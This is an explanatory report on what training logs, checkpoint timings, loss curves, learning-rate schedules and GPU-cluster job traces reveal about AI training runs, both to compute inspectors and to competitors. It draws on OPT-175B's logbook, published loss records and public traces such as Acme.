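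An outsider could have seen the improvement from just the step numbers before and after each restart. If failures are random and the run always resumes from its latest checkpoint, each failure should lose about half a checkpoint interval of training on average. If rollbacks regularly exceed a whole interval, the latest checkpoint was unusable or the engineers chose an older one. The shorter rollbacks could also be partly luck, and two runs from one laboratory aren't enough to distinguish luck from better software.

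The laboratory later began saving checkpoints asynchronously. The run copies its state into the servers' ordinary memory, which takes little time, and a separate process sends the copy to storage while training continues. In tests with a 30-minute interval on models of 7 and 123 billion parameters, this reduced the training time lost to saving by factors of 3.6 to 58.7. A 58.7-fold reduction would make the best interval under the rule nearly eight times shorter. If a team kept its 30-minute interval after such a change, using the rule to work backward from the interval would give the old save time, which would be almost 60 times too long.

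### Saving at every step

Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance system that saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. Each GPU copies its share of the state to its server's memory while the next calculations run. It also sends a backup to another server when the training network would otherwise be idle. The system picks a backup server that is unlikely to be taken out of service at the same time as the first, so one fault shouldn't destroy both copies.

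Tests of ByteDance's checkpointing system used mixture-of-experts models with 70 and 256 billion parameters and up to 16,384 GPUs. With the standard method in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, every save stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds, and saving at each step cut utilisation to around 40% of its normal level. The ByteDance system stopped training for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds and kept utilisation above 99% of normal.

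When saving pauses training this briefly, the interval between saves no longer depends on the failure rate. With a 0.02-second pause and one failure every 3.1 hours, the rule gives an interval of 21 seconds, which is only a few steps on a large run. If failures were ten times rarer, it would give 67 seconds, but a team might well keep saving at every step because it would gain so little by changing. The interval doesn't depend on the speed of central storage either, because the copies stay on the training servers. The interval would then show only how long a step takes, and even that would be hard to observe because a log of central storage would contain none of these saves.

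Frequent checkpoints make rollbacks easier to interpret. A run that saves at every step should lose no more than a step or two when a machine fails. If it goes back further, the engineers probably rolled it back on purpose, perhaps to check new code or undo a bad change.

Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind described a similar method for training its Gemini models, with copies kept in the memory of other machines. But a power cut could erase every copy held in memory, so Epoch AI expects teams to keep writing some checkpoints to permanent storage for such emergencies and for planned maintenance. Teams also need saved copies for evaluation jobs, which test the model as it trains. An outsider could still estimate the model's parameter count from the size of those files, but their timing would reflect the maintenance and testing schedule.

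## What learning-rate changes and loss curves show

A storage log can show that a run went back to an earlier checkpoint, but it seldom shows why. The reason is often clear from the learning rate and the loss. If the loss shoots up and the run then resumes from an older step at a lower learning rate, the engineers were almost certainly dealing with unstable training rather than a broken GPU. A logbook can also record what they suspected and what else they tried.

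Meta AI documented the training of OPT-175B unusually fully. It released "all our notes documenting the development process", and the paper summarises the main changes to the settings, so a reader can compare the method Meta planned with the one it used.

### The planned schedule

Zhang and colleagues planned to raise OPT-175B's learning rate from zero to 1.2 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps, then lower it linearly to a tenth of that peak over 300 billion tokens, or about 150,000 steps at 2 million tokens per batch. The rate starts low, in a phase called warm-up, because a new model's weights are random and its first gradients can be large and erratic. The warm-up covered 4 billion tokens, more than ten times as many as for the smaller models in the OPT family.

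An outsider can work out where a straight-line schedule is planned to end long before the run gets there. Suppose they had two learning-rate readings from this run, 1.02 × 10^-4 at 50 billion tokens and 0.84 × 10^-4 at 100 billion. The rate is falling by 0.18 × 10^-4 every 50 billion tokens, so it will reach a tenth of its peak at 300 billion. The model formula then gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for the whole run, with two-thirds of it still to come. Inspectors might value the warning, because GPU-hours and saved checkpoints measure only the compute a run has already used.

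Other schedules reveal less about how long a run will be. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's learning rate started to fall only after 28 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. If the rate was constant between the warm-up and that point, nobody could have worked out the run's length from the learning rates in the first 60% of the log.

Within the OPT family, the peak learning rate falls as the models grow, from 6 × 10^-4 for the smallest to 0.8 × 10^-4 for the 66-billion-parameter model. It then rises to 1.2 × 10^-4 for OPT-175B, which used the same batch size as the 66B model. The team had to cut the rate during the OPT-175B run, so the peak may have been too high. But training can diverge for other reasons, and a single run can't show whether a lower peak would have prevented the divergence.

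### Choosing where to restart

When training diverges, the loss climbs and doesn't come back down. One common cause is a learning rate that is too high. A step overshoots, which makes the next gradient larger, so the next step overshoots by more. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B could recover if they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

The team then had to decide which checkpoint to go back to. One saved just before the loss rose might already contain the fault, while a much older one would waste days of work. Besides the loss, they relied on the norm, or overall size, of the activations in the model's final layer, which spiked when the loss diverged, and on the loss scalar, which a loss curve doesn't show.

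OPT-175B's weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10^-8 or above 65,504. Many gradients are smaller than the lower limit and would round to zero. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a loss scalar before the backward pass, which scales up every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by that scalar before updating the weights. For example, a gradient of 10^-8 would round to zero, but a scalar of 1,024 turns it into about 10^-5, which FP16 can store.

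The software adjusts the scalar during the run. Typically, it skips a step and halves the scalar whenever a gradient exceeds the upper limit, and doubles the scalar after many steps without an overflow. A scalar of 65,536 would need 17 halvings to fall below 1. Below 1, the scalar shrinks the gradients instead of magnifying them, because FP16 can't hold them at their natural size. A scalar falling toward zero is therefore a sign that the gradients are out of control.

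Zhang and colleagues picked restart points at which the scalar was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norms fell instead of growing without limit. Another team training in FP16 could use the same rule, though meeting the second condition may take trial and error because the activations after a restart depend on the new learning rate.

Resetting only the scalar recovered the run from some divergences but not others. This makes sense if the scalar had sometimes only fallen too low, so that small gradients vanished and the model stopped learning properly. When the gradients themselves were exploding, the reset scalar would soon have collapsed again.

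Meta's team had taken another precaution against the limits of FP16. Averaging the gradients from N GPUs requires adding them up and dividing by N. Dividing after the addition risks exceeding FP16's upper limit, while dividing before it risks rounding small gradients to zero. The team therefore divided by √N before the addition and by √N again after it. With 100 GPUs, that would mean dividing by 10 each time.

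Zhang and colleagues also plotted the model's performance on validation text, which it doesn't train on, and found that changes in the learning rate clearly affected it. Lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss for a while even in a healthy run, because the weights take smaller steps and settle instead of bouncing around, so an improvement right after a cut doesn't show that the old rate was causing problems.

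### Clipping, a new optimiser and new software

Gradient clipping limits the damage one bad batch can do. If the combined norm of all the gradients exceeds a threshold, the software shrinks them proportionally to bring the norm down to the threshold. Early in training, OPT-175B's team lowered the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which improved stability. Gradients with a norm of 5 would have shrunk to 20% of their size under the old threshold and to 6% under the new one.

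The effect on the weights is smaller than one would expect from those numbers. AdamW divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so shrinking every gradient equally makes little difference. The lower threshold matters mainly when one gradient is much larger than the ones before it. Another team would do better to check its own gradient norms before copying the value of 0.3, since a threshold that the norms never exceed has no effect.

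The team also tried plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps no running averages and moves each weight in proportion to its latest gradient. Progress soon levelled off, and they went back to AdamW. SGD applies one learning rate to gradients of very different sizes, so a rate that suits one layer can be far too small for another. Finished recipes rarely include failed experiments like this, but knowing about them can save a rival money, since a single day on 992 GPUs uses about 23,800 GPU-hours.

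Switching to a newer version of Megatron reduced the pressure on the activation norms and sped up training. An outsider who saw only the higher throughput would have taken this for a pure efficiency gain. ByteDance's engineers guard against that mistake by repeating a few steps after an upgrade and comparing the losses. The upgrade is also harder to learn from than the clipping threshold, because a new version contains many changes, any of which could have helped.

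Smaller experiments might not have exposed these problems. A talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered both mid-training numerical instabilities and the limits of transferring results from small-scale experiments. This is one reason a logbook from a very large run can be useful for more than its list of settings, especially since few teams can afford to repeat such a run just to see what fails.

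### Repeated text and a thinly disguised cloud provider

The OPT-175B records also indicate how much data a full run would repeat. Zhang and colleagues planned the learning-rate schedule over 300 billion tokens but estimated the whole training corpus at roughly 180 billion. A run that completes the schedule would therefore read each passage about 1.67 times on average, and at least about 120 billion of its tokens would be repeats. Some datasets may have been repeated more than others, but we can't tell which from these two totals.

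A repeated token takes as many FLOP to process as a new one, so an inspector estimating compute can use the 300 billion tokens processed and ignore the 180 billion in the dataset. The smaller number is more interesting to a competitor, because it shows how much usable text Meta had for this model and that Meta was willing to reuse it rather than train for a shorter time or accept lower-quality data.

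Zhang and colleagues also link the choice of data to stability. Using a model of 1.3 billion parameters, they found that parts of the Pile, a public collection of text datasets, increased the risk of spikes in the gradient norm. They left those parts out, so they evidently thought some warnings from small experiments were worth acting on. A later team could start by excluding the same data, though the paper doesn't separate the parts that caused spikes from those that Meta considered unsuitable for other reasons.

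The logbook refers to the company that hosted the GPUs only as the "CSP", for cloud service provider, or "cloud". Meta also released a logbook for its smaller comparison models, in which the same tools appear with "azure" in place of "cloud", as in "fixmyazure". The main logbook also contains many terms specific to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone comparing the two documents could identify the provider without inside knowledge. Developers who release logs gain little by replacing a name in one file if the original remains in another.

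### Quieter logs

Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 paper reported few loss spikes and no interventions to correct a divergence. That run used BF16, which covers nearly the same range of values as a 32-bit floating-point number and so doesn't normally need a loss scalar. This removed one problem that OPT-175B's engineers had to manage, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the training was so stable.

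A stable training run can be more useful to a competitor than an unstable one if the developer publishes its settings. OPT-175B's records describe repairs, some of which didn't always work. The Llama 3 paper gives a schedule, batch sizes and a model design that worked together at 405 billion parameters. Without those settings, a loss curve would show only that Meta had found a stable combination.

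In the K2-Horizon run of 2026, an automatic monitor restarted training when the loss jumped, as OPT-175B's engineers had done by hand. At step 200,500, forty-odd retries from about 20 steps back failed, and the run recovered after going back about 520 steps.

One explanation is that the state saved at step 200,500 was already unhealthy. If the run saw the same text again after the longer rollback, the text alone couldn't have been the cause. OPT-175B's team had avoided such checkpoints by checking the loss scalar and activation norms. An automatic monitor could also avoid them by going back further after each failed attempt, say 20 steps, then 100, then 500. That would waste far less time than forty identical retries, and another team could get the idea from the step numbers alone.

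### What a loss curve adds

A loss curve can sometimes show when a developer changed its data mixture, which step counts and GPU layouts can't. Code is generally easier to predict than prose, so the loss will probably drop if the share of code suddenly goes up, even if the model hasn't improved. A sharp, lasting shift in loss with no change in the learning rate or batch size suggests new data, but it doesn't show what the data was. A gradual change in the mixture might not be visible.

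To compare models, an outsider needs their losses on the same text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Each token in the test text has a value, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average of these values is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

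The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss per token. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total loss of 900. If a new tokeniser cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, its loss per token rises to 1.00. A model with a new tokeniser could therefore look worse than its predecessor even if it was better. Developers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead.

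Outsiders who have a model's weights can measure its loss without the developer's log. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base versions of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, meaning the models as they stood after pre-training. Ivanov tested them on code, web text and other material from after their training data ended, and corrected for the tokenisers. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

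### OpenAI's record of 13 models

OpenAI published such a record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. He acknowledges that the numbers let competitors see more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

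The record gives the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of files from OpenAI's codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The middle column below converts each figure to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
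|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

The changes in loss look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that a model at 0.76 would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI connected that loss to that ability only afterward, and its expectation for a model at 0.68 is a forecast that the loss alone can't establish either.

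METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model that appears on the chart.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on the slow period. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, and it came at the start of that period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The first line therefore combines one early improvement with a long plateau, and fitting it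 differently would change the ratio. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

The fall since February is easier to trust. At METR's rate, it would amount to about 0.12 by mid-November, more than the decline its fitted line gives for the previous three years combined. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, twelve days after OpenAI published its own. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear. Anthropic used different test data, so the two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable.

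Some of the plateau might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the chart may not correct for the new tokeniser that arrived with GPT-4o. Its larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which would have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is also concerned that recent models train more heavily on code and so have an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters little, because losses on code and on other text were strongly correlated in the open models. But OpenAI's data mixture could be quite different from theirs.

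### What could have caused the fall

OpenAI's chart gives a date and a loss for each model. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. An inspector would want that too, since the chart doesn't show whether a developer lowered the loss by using more compute, finding better data, improving the model's design or fixing a fault.

It might seem possible to work backward from the loss to the compute. A common form of scaling law, with compute C, is

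loss = e + k / C^γ

where e is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and γ are constants that the developer finds by experiment. Suppose a company's loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and only its compute had changed. If the floor is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, compute must have risen 14-fold. With a floor of 0.5 and a γ of 0.05, it must have risen about 5,500-fold. These constants are illustrative, but an outsider has no good way to choose between them, and OpenAI almost certainly changed much more than its compute.

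In a comment in *gw's Shortform*, the user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once in a model code-named Spud. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's lines. OpenAI could then have used the computing capacity it had built up to train several larger models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which would fit the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

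This explanation fits the plateau well, and gw criticises METR for leaving it out. It would also mean that the seven-fold acceleration is partly a one-off recovery, and so a poor guide to how fast the loss will fall next year. But gw doesn't claim to have proved it, and the evidence is mostly a match between dates. The published record has only one point per model. A step-by-step loss curve for each model, with its learning rate and batch size, would be a much better test. If OpenAI had fixed an old fault, for instance, the curves might show that the new runs were more stable than the old ones.

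Even a complete pre-training record would miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates that open models with the same loss gain 6.9 points a year on a similar index, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gain.

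Regulators who used loss instead of compute would therefore replace one flawed measure with another. A compute total doesn't reflect improvements in method, which is why one METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks loss is the better measure for pacing AI development. But a developer can manipulate its loss more easily than its electricity bill. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable.

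### How secret the settings are

Developers' objections to handing over a logbook are weaker if its contents soon become common knowledge, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do. Meta said it hoped the OPT-175B notes would help newcomers to the field. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) identifies, for each year from 2019 to 2025, a published recipe that combined that year's publicly known improvements, including optimisers and learning-rate schedules. Some knowledge also goes out of date. OPT-175B's careful handling of the loss scalar was of little use to teams that had moved to BF16.

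Patel and Han also tested whether data matters more than these settings. They trained small models on every pairing of each year's model recipe with each year's best public text collection, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so their combined factor is about 44. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

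Patel and Han warn that the result may not carry over to the largest models. OPT-175B used 43,000 times as much compute as their biggest models, and Llama 3 405B nearly four million times as much. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. Large ones may do better with a bigger collection of lower average quality, because strict filtering would leave so little text that the run would have to repeat it dozens of times. If the result did carry over, a developer could show inspectors its learning rates and still keep most of its advantage, as long as it withheld the data.

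They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large runs possible. A clipping threshold that stops a run from diverging could save weeks on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, but it might save no time on a small model that was never going to diverge, so it would hardly show up in their experiment. Patel and Han could also test only public recipes, so their results can't show how much a leading developer has learned that nobody has published.

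The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for recent settings from very large runs, and it weakens as rivals catch up or change their methods. An inspector who needed a logbook only to confirm a past compute total could agree to wait a year for the learning rates, but one who wanted to predict a run's size from the slope of its learning-rate schedule would need them while they were still valuable to rivals.

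## What a whole cluster's job trace shows

A job trace for a whole cluster can show how a developer divides its GPUs among training, testing and research. Learning rates and losses describe one training run at a time, while the cluster's scheduler also records the jobs around that run, including small experiments, tests of half-trained models, and jobs that crash within seconds because of a mistyped file name. Sharing the trace reveals no losses, learning rates or code, but a rival who can work out the purpose of each job will still learn something about how the developer works.

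### The public traces

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares Shanghai AI Laboratory's trace, Acme, with three older ones. The table adds a trace that Alibaba released in 2026.

| Trace | Collected | Length | Jobs | GPUs | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Philly | 2017 | 3 months | 113,000 | 2,490 | Unnamed, with 12 or 24 GB of memory |
| SenseTime Helios | 2020 | 6 months | 3.36 million | 6,416 | 1080 Ti, V100 |
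| Alibaba PAI | 2020 | 2 months | 1.26 million | 6,742 | T4, P100, V100 |
| Acme | 2023 | 6 months | 1.09 million | 4,704 | A100 |
| Alibaba ASI | 2025 | 6 months | 14 million | 155,410 | H800, H20, A100 and others |

The three older clusters ran many kinds of machine learning. PAI's users requested an average of 0.7 GPUs per job, since several jobs could share a GPU, and single-GPU jobs took more than 68% of its GPU time. In Acme, whose two clusters are for developing language models, single-GPU jobs took less than 2% of GPU time.

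*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest trace, from a cluster that serves 81 of Alibaba's departments. The trace includes each job's priority, the work type and model type the user entered, and network data. The paper lists no job types or priorities for the Helios and PAI traces, and job types but no priorities for Acme.

The largest generative AI job in the ASI trace ran on more than 2,000 GPUs and used over 800,000 GPU-hours. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of Llama 3 405B's training compute. The trace leaves out the pre-training runs of the largest foundation models, which usually take place on dedicated clusters and are the runs a compute threshold is meant to catch.

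Other recent releases are narrower. StepFun's *InfiniteHBD-Trace* covers 348 days of faults on 400 servers used for pre-training, but doesn't record jobs. *ATLAS* is a cleaned version of the PAI trace for predicting how long jobs will take. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes Acme and Alibaba's traces as job-level observations, meaning they don't show how engineers split a model among GPUs. Acme dates from 2023 but is still the most useful of these traces for studying how one laboratory builds large language models.

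### What ran on Acme's two clusters

Of Acme's 1.09 million jobs, about 410,000 used only ordinary processors. The rest divided very unevenly between the two clusters.

| | Seren | Kalos |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,288 | 2,416 |
| GPU jobs | 664,000 | 20,000 |
| Average GPUs per job | 5.7 | 26.8 |
| Pre-training's share of jobs | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Pre-training's share of GPU time | 69.5% | 94.0% |

Evaluation jobs made up 92.9% of the jobs in Kalos but used only 0.8% of the GPU time. The average pre-training job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. Counting jobs instead of GPU time would therefore greatly overstate how much of the laboratory's computing went to testing models.

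The number of GPUs and the dates alone limit what Kalos could have trained. From March to August 2023, its GPUs could supply at most 10.7 million GPU-hours. If every chip had run continuously at 57% of its peak, the best figure for A100s in the efficiency research described earlier, they would have performed 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A run confined to Kalos and those six months therefore couldn't have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector would still have to ask about work done before March, after August or on other clusters.

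The median job lasted two minutes in both of Acme's clusters, and the average job in Philly lasted 12.8 times as long as the average in Acme. The laboratory suggests four reasons why Acme's jobs were shorter: faster hardware, more GPUs per job, the large number of small evaluation jobs, and the many jobs that never finished. Even among pre-training jobs, fewer than 5% ran for over a day, because failures kept interrupting them.

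One training run can therefore fill many rows of a trace. The two Meta research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied deliberately split long runs by limiting every job to seven days. To reconstruct a run, an outsider would look for jobs from the same user with the same number of GPUs, each starting soon after the previous one ended. This is easier after a hardware failure, because Meta's scheduler restarts the job under the same job number.

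### Sorting jobs by type

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted its jobs into categories using the production division each came from and metadata such as the job's name. A job called "eval-7b", for example, would be easy to classify as evaluation, especially if it came from a division that tests models. The other categories were pre-training, fine-tuning, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), debugging, and "Other" for jobs the laboratory couldn't classify.

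*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a similar method for an academic cluster. The method sorts jobs into serving, batch inference, training and other work, using rules based on keywords in the job metadata.

The published Acme trace omits the job names but keeps the label derived from them, so outsiders don't have to repeat the sorting. Without the label, three clues would remain.

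The number of GPUs is the most useful clue to a job's type. Pre-training jobs often asked for more than 100, while evaluation jobs typically asked for fewer than four. Kalos jobs with at least 256 GPUs took just over 96% of the GPU time, close to the 94.0% that the laboratory's own labels assign to pre-training. An outsider could therefore estimate pre-training's share of Kalos by counting all those jobs as pre-training, with little need for the names.

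Duration is much less useful for telling job types apart. Pre-training jobs ran longest, but their median duration was within a factor of ten of the medians for other types. Debugging jobs are especially hard to identify because they came in all sizes.

The third clue is timing. The laboratory tested each checkpoint on around 60 datasets and typically submitted the evaluation jobs together, at low priority. Most of the GPUs were reserved for pre-training, so these jobs waited longer in the queue than any other type, despite being small and short. If about 60 small jobs arrive almost at once and then wait in the queue, they are very probably testing a new checkpoint.

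A priority column would make the sorting even easier. In the ASI trace, offline inference, which includes evaluation and the generation of training data, is 21.6% of the workload, and 98.6% of it runs at low priority. Almost everything else runs at high priority. If both percentages measure the workload in the same way, about 94% of low-priority work is offline inference.

A rule that works on Kalos may fail on a cluster with a different purpose. Researchers using Meta's research clusters also worked on vision and many other subjects, so jobs on 4,000 GPUs took only 12% of the GPU time, and a job on 256 GPUs could have been training almost any kind of model.

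### What the mix of jobs discloses

Bursts of evaluation jobs show how often a laboratory tests its models. At 60 jobs per checkpoint, the roughly 18,600 evaluation jobs in Kalos would cover 310 checkpoints, or 1.7 a day. A single run that saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the interval the laboratory used in its tests of faster saving, would produce 48 a day. If the laboratory saved that often, it would not be testing every checkpoint.

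Seren probably accounts for most of the difference. Most of its 664,000 GPU jobs were evaluations, enough to test at least 30 checkpoints a day. A rival could also use the time between bursts of evaluation jobs to estimate how often a run saved a checkpoint for testing, without seeing the storage log.

The pattern depends on the laboratory's software, though. One test of a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% checking the answers while the GPU was idle. The laboratory then built a system that loads the model once per server, combines small datasets into one job, splits large ones, and moves the checking to CPUs. On 63 datasets, the new system finished 1.3 times as fast as the old one with one server and 1.8 times as fast with four. After such a change, a checkpoint no longer produces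 one GPU job per dataset, so an outsider who still divided the job count by 60 would get the wrong number of checkpoints.

In the Acme trace, only Seren had jobs labelled as fine-tuning or multimodal work, while Kalos was used almost entirely for pre-training. A competitor could learn from the labels alone that the laboratory was developing multimodal models, and could track how many GPUs it gave them each month.

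Node counts can show when a project moves from training to fine-tuning, even without labels. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analysed a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, with eight GPUs in each server, or node, while a single project had exclusive use of it. The project continued pre-training two existing models of about 70 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them for medical records.

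| Job size | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2–4 nodes | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5–16 nodes | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

From mid-January to early March 2025, engineers regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. Jobs on 3 to 16 nodes became more common from mid-February, which Konishi and colleagues interpret as the likely start of fine-tuning. A competitor watching these counts could have guessed, several weeks before the project ended, that the main training was nearly over.

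The longest jobs also fit that interpretation. The cluster's designers had planned for further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. That takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or two weeks on 32 nodes at Llama 3's speed. Of the jobs on 17 to 32 nodes, 13.6% ran for more than a week. The same jobs kept their GPUs busy a median of 98.4% of the time, compared with around 20% for jobs on one or two nodes, many of which were preparing data or testing models.

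### Failed, cancelled and completed jobs

About 40% of Acme's jobs failed, but they used only 10% of the GPU time. Jobs that finished normally used 20–30%. Users cancelled about 7% of jobs, which used more than 60%. On the Japanese cluster, cancelled jobs used 73.5% of the GPU time and failed jobs used 0.3%.

An outsider who counted only completed jobs would therefore miss most of the training. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often deliberately set the maximum number of steps far too high, watch the loss, and cancel the job once the model stops improving. Shanghai AI Laboratory's users also cancelled jobs to change settings after a loss spike, and to stop jobs that had hung without an error message. The trace labels all of these jobs "cancelled", whatever the reason. Counting every cancelled job would overestimate compute, because hung jobs add GPU time to the trace without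 doing any training.

To find out why jobs failed, the laboratory analysed logs from 32,500 tasks in Kalos and 675 pre-training tasks in Seren. The totals below are sums from its list of 29 error types.

| Cause | Failures | Share of failures | Share of failed jobs' GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as GPUs, links between them and storage | 281 | 11% | 82% |
| Training framework, such as running out of memory | 404 | 16% | 15% |
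| Users' scripts, such as missing files | 1,890 | 73% | 3% |

Script errors usually stop a job almost at once. The median job with a missing file failed after 24 seconds. Failures of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, hit jobs that had run for an average of 14 hours on 800 GPUs. More than half of the infrastructure failures were connection errors, and the median one stopped a single-GPU job after 30 seconds. The other 134 infrastructure failures were 5% of all failures but accounted for 79% of the GPU time used by failed jobs.

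Checkpoints saved some of that work. The averages in the laboratory's list imply that the failed jobs had used 1.7 million GPU-hours in total, about 8% of what both clusters could have supplied. That is fairly close to the separate figure of 10%.

The overall failure rate is harder to reconcile with the rest of the data. The laboratory reports that about 40% of jobs failed, with a similar pattern in both clusters. But evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs in Kalos, and only 6.7% of those ran into errors. Even if every other job failed, the rate there could be no more than about 13%. Perhaps the scheduler marks some jobs as failed when their logs show no error, or the two analyses count different sets of jobs. An inspector who wanted to use failure rates would need to know what counts as "failed" in the scheduler's records.

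Some failures reveal what the laboratory was training. Runs of 7-billion-parameter models in Kalos tended to overheat the GPUs, because the engineers had cut communication delays so far that the chips were rarely idle. The server room warmed by about 5°C, and most of these failures came in July 2023, then the hottest month on record. Better cooling greatly reduced the failures. A competitor would learn from this the size of the models in training that summer and that their training software was unusually efficient.

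### How much compute goes to experiments

Pre-training took 94.0% of the GPU time in Kalos and 69.5% in Seren, or about 82% overall if both clusters were equally busy. Estimates for other developers suggest that most of their compute did not go to the models they released, so the laboratory may not have spent most of its compute on released models either, despite the high pre-training share.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, including GPT-4.5's, used a minority of the company's research and development compute. The rest went to experiments on scaling, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. To see whether this was typical, Epoch AI looked at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute in their stock market listings in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Epoch AI could estimate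 how much of that spending went to final runs. It was a minority at both companies too.

The contrast with Acme comes largely from what "pre-training" includes. The laboratory used that label for about 640 jobs in Kalos and 6,000 in Seren, on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. An abandoned run would have the same label as the run that produced a released model, and a small test of a new learning rate might too. The laboratory called its 104-billion-parameter model "an early attempt".

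To separate experiments from final runs, an outsider would have to link the jobs belonging to each run and then find out which runs led to a release. A run's size would help identify the largest final runs, since few laboratories can spare most of a cluster for a run they expect to discard, but a final run of a small model might use fewer GPUs than an experiment on a large one.

The mix of work has probably also changed since 2023. In the ASI trace, offline inference takes a slightly larger share of the workload than training, 21.6% against 19.5%, and 98% of it involves generative models. The designers of the Japanese cluster planned for data generation to use up to 100 nodes at once, which is the entire machine. A developer that trains on synthetic text could use a lot of compute on jobs that look like evaluation in a trace, even though their output is part of the training recipe.

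Company accounts are even less detailed than job traces. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, but neither figure separates final runs from experiments. If final runs made up a fifth of a company's spending, for example, an inspector who divided all of the spending among its releases would get estimates of the final runs' cost that were five times too high on average.

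### What the scheduler doesn't record

Sorting jobs may usually be harder than it was in Acme. For *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) collected the scheduler's records of 500,000 jobs on Harvard's Kempner AI cluster, hoping to predict how fast language models would run on different GPUs. They could identify only 903 of the jobs (0.18%) as resembling vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The records included how busy the GPUs were and how each job ended, but not the job's model, number format, or tokens processed per second. They concluded that such records can't support a cluster-wide predictor of speed.

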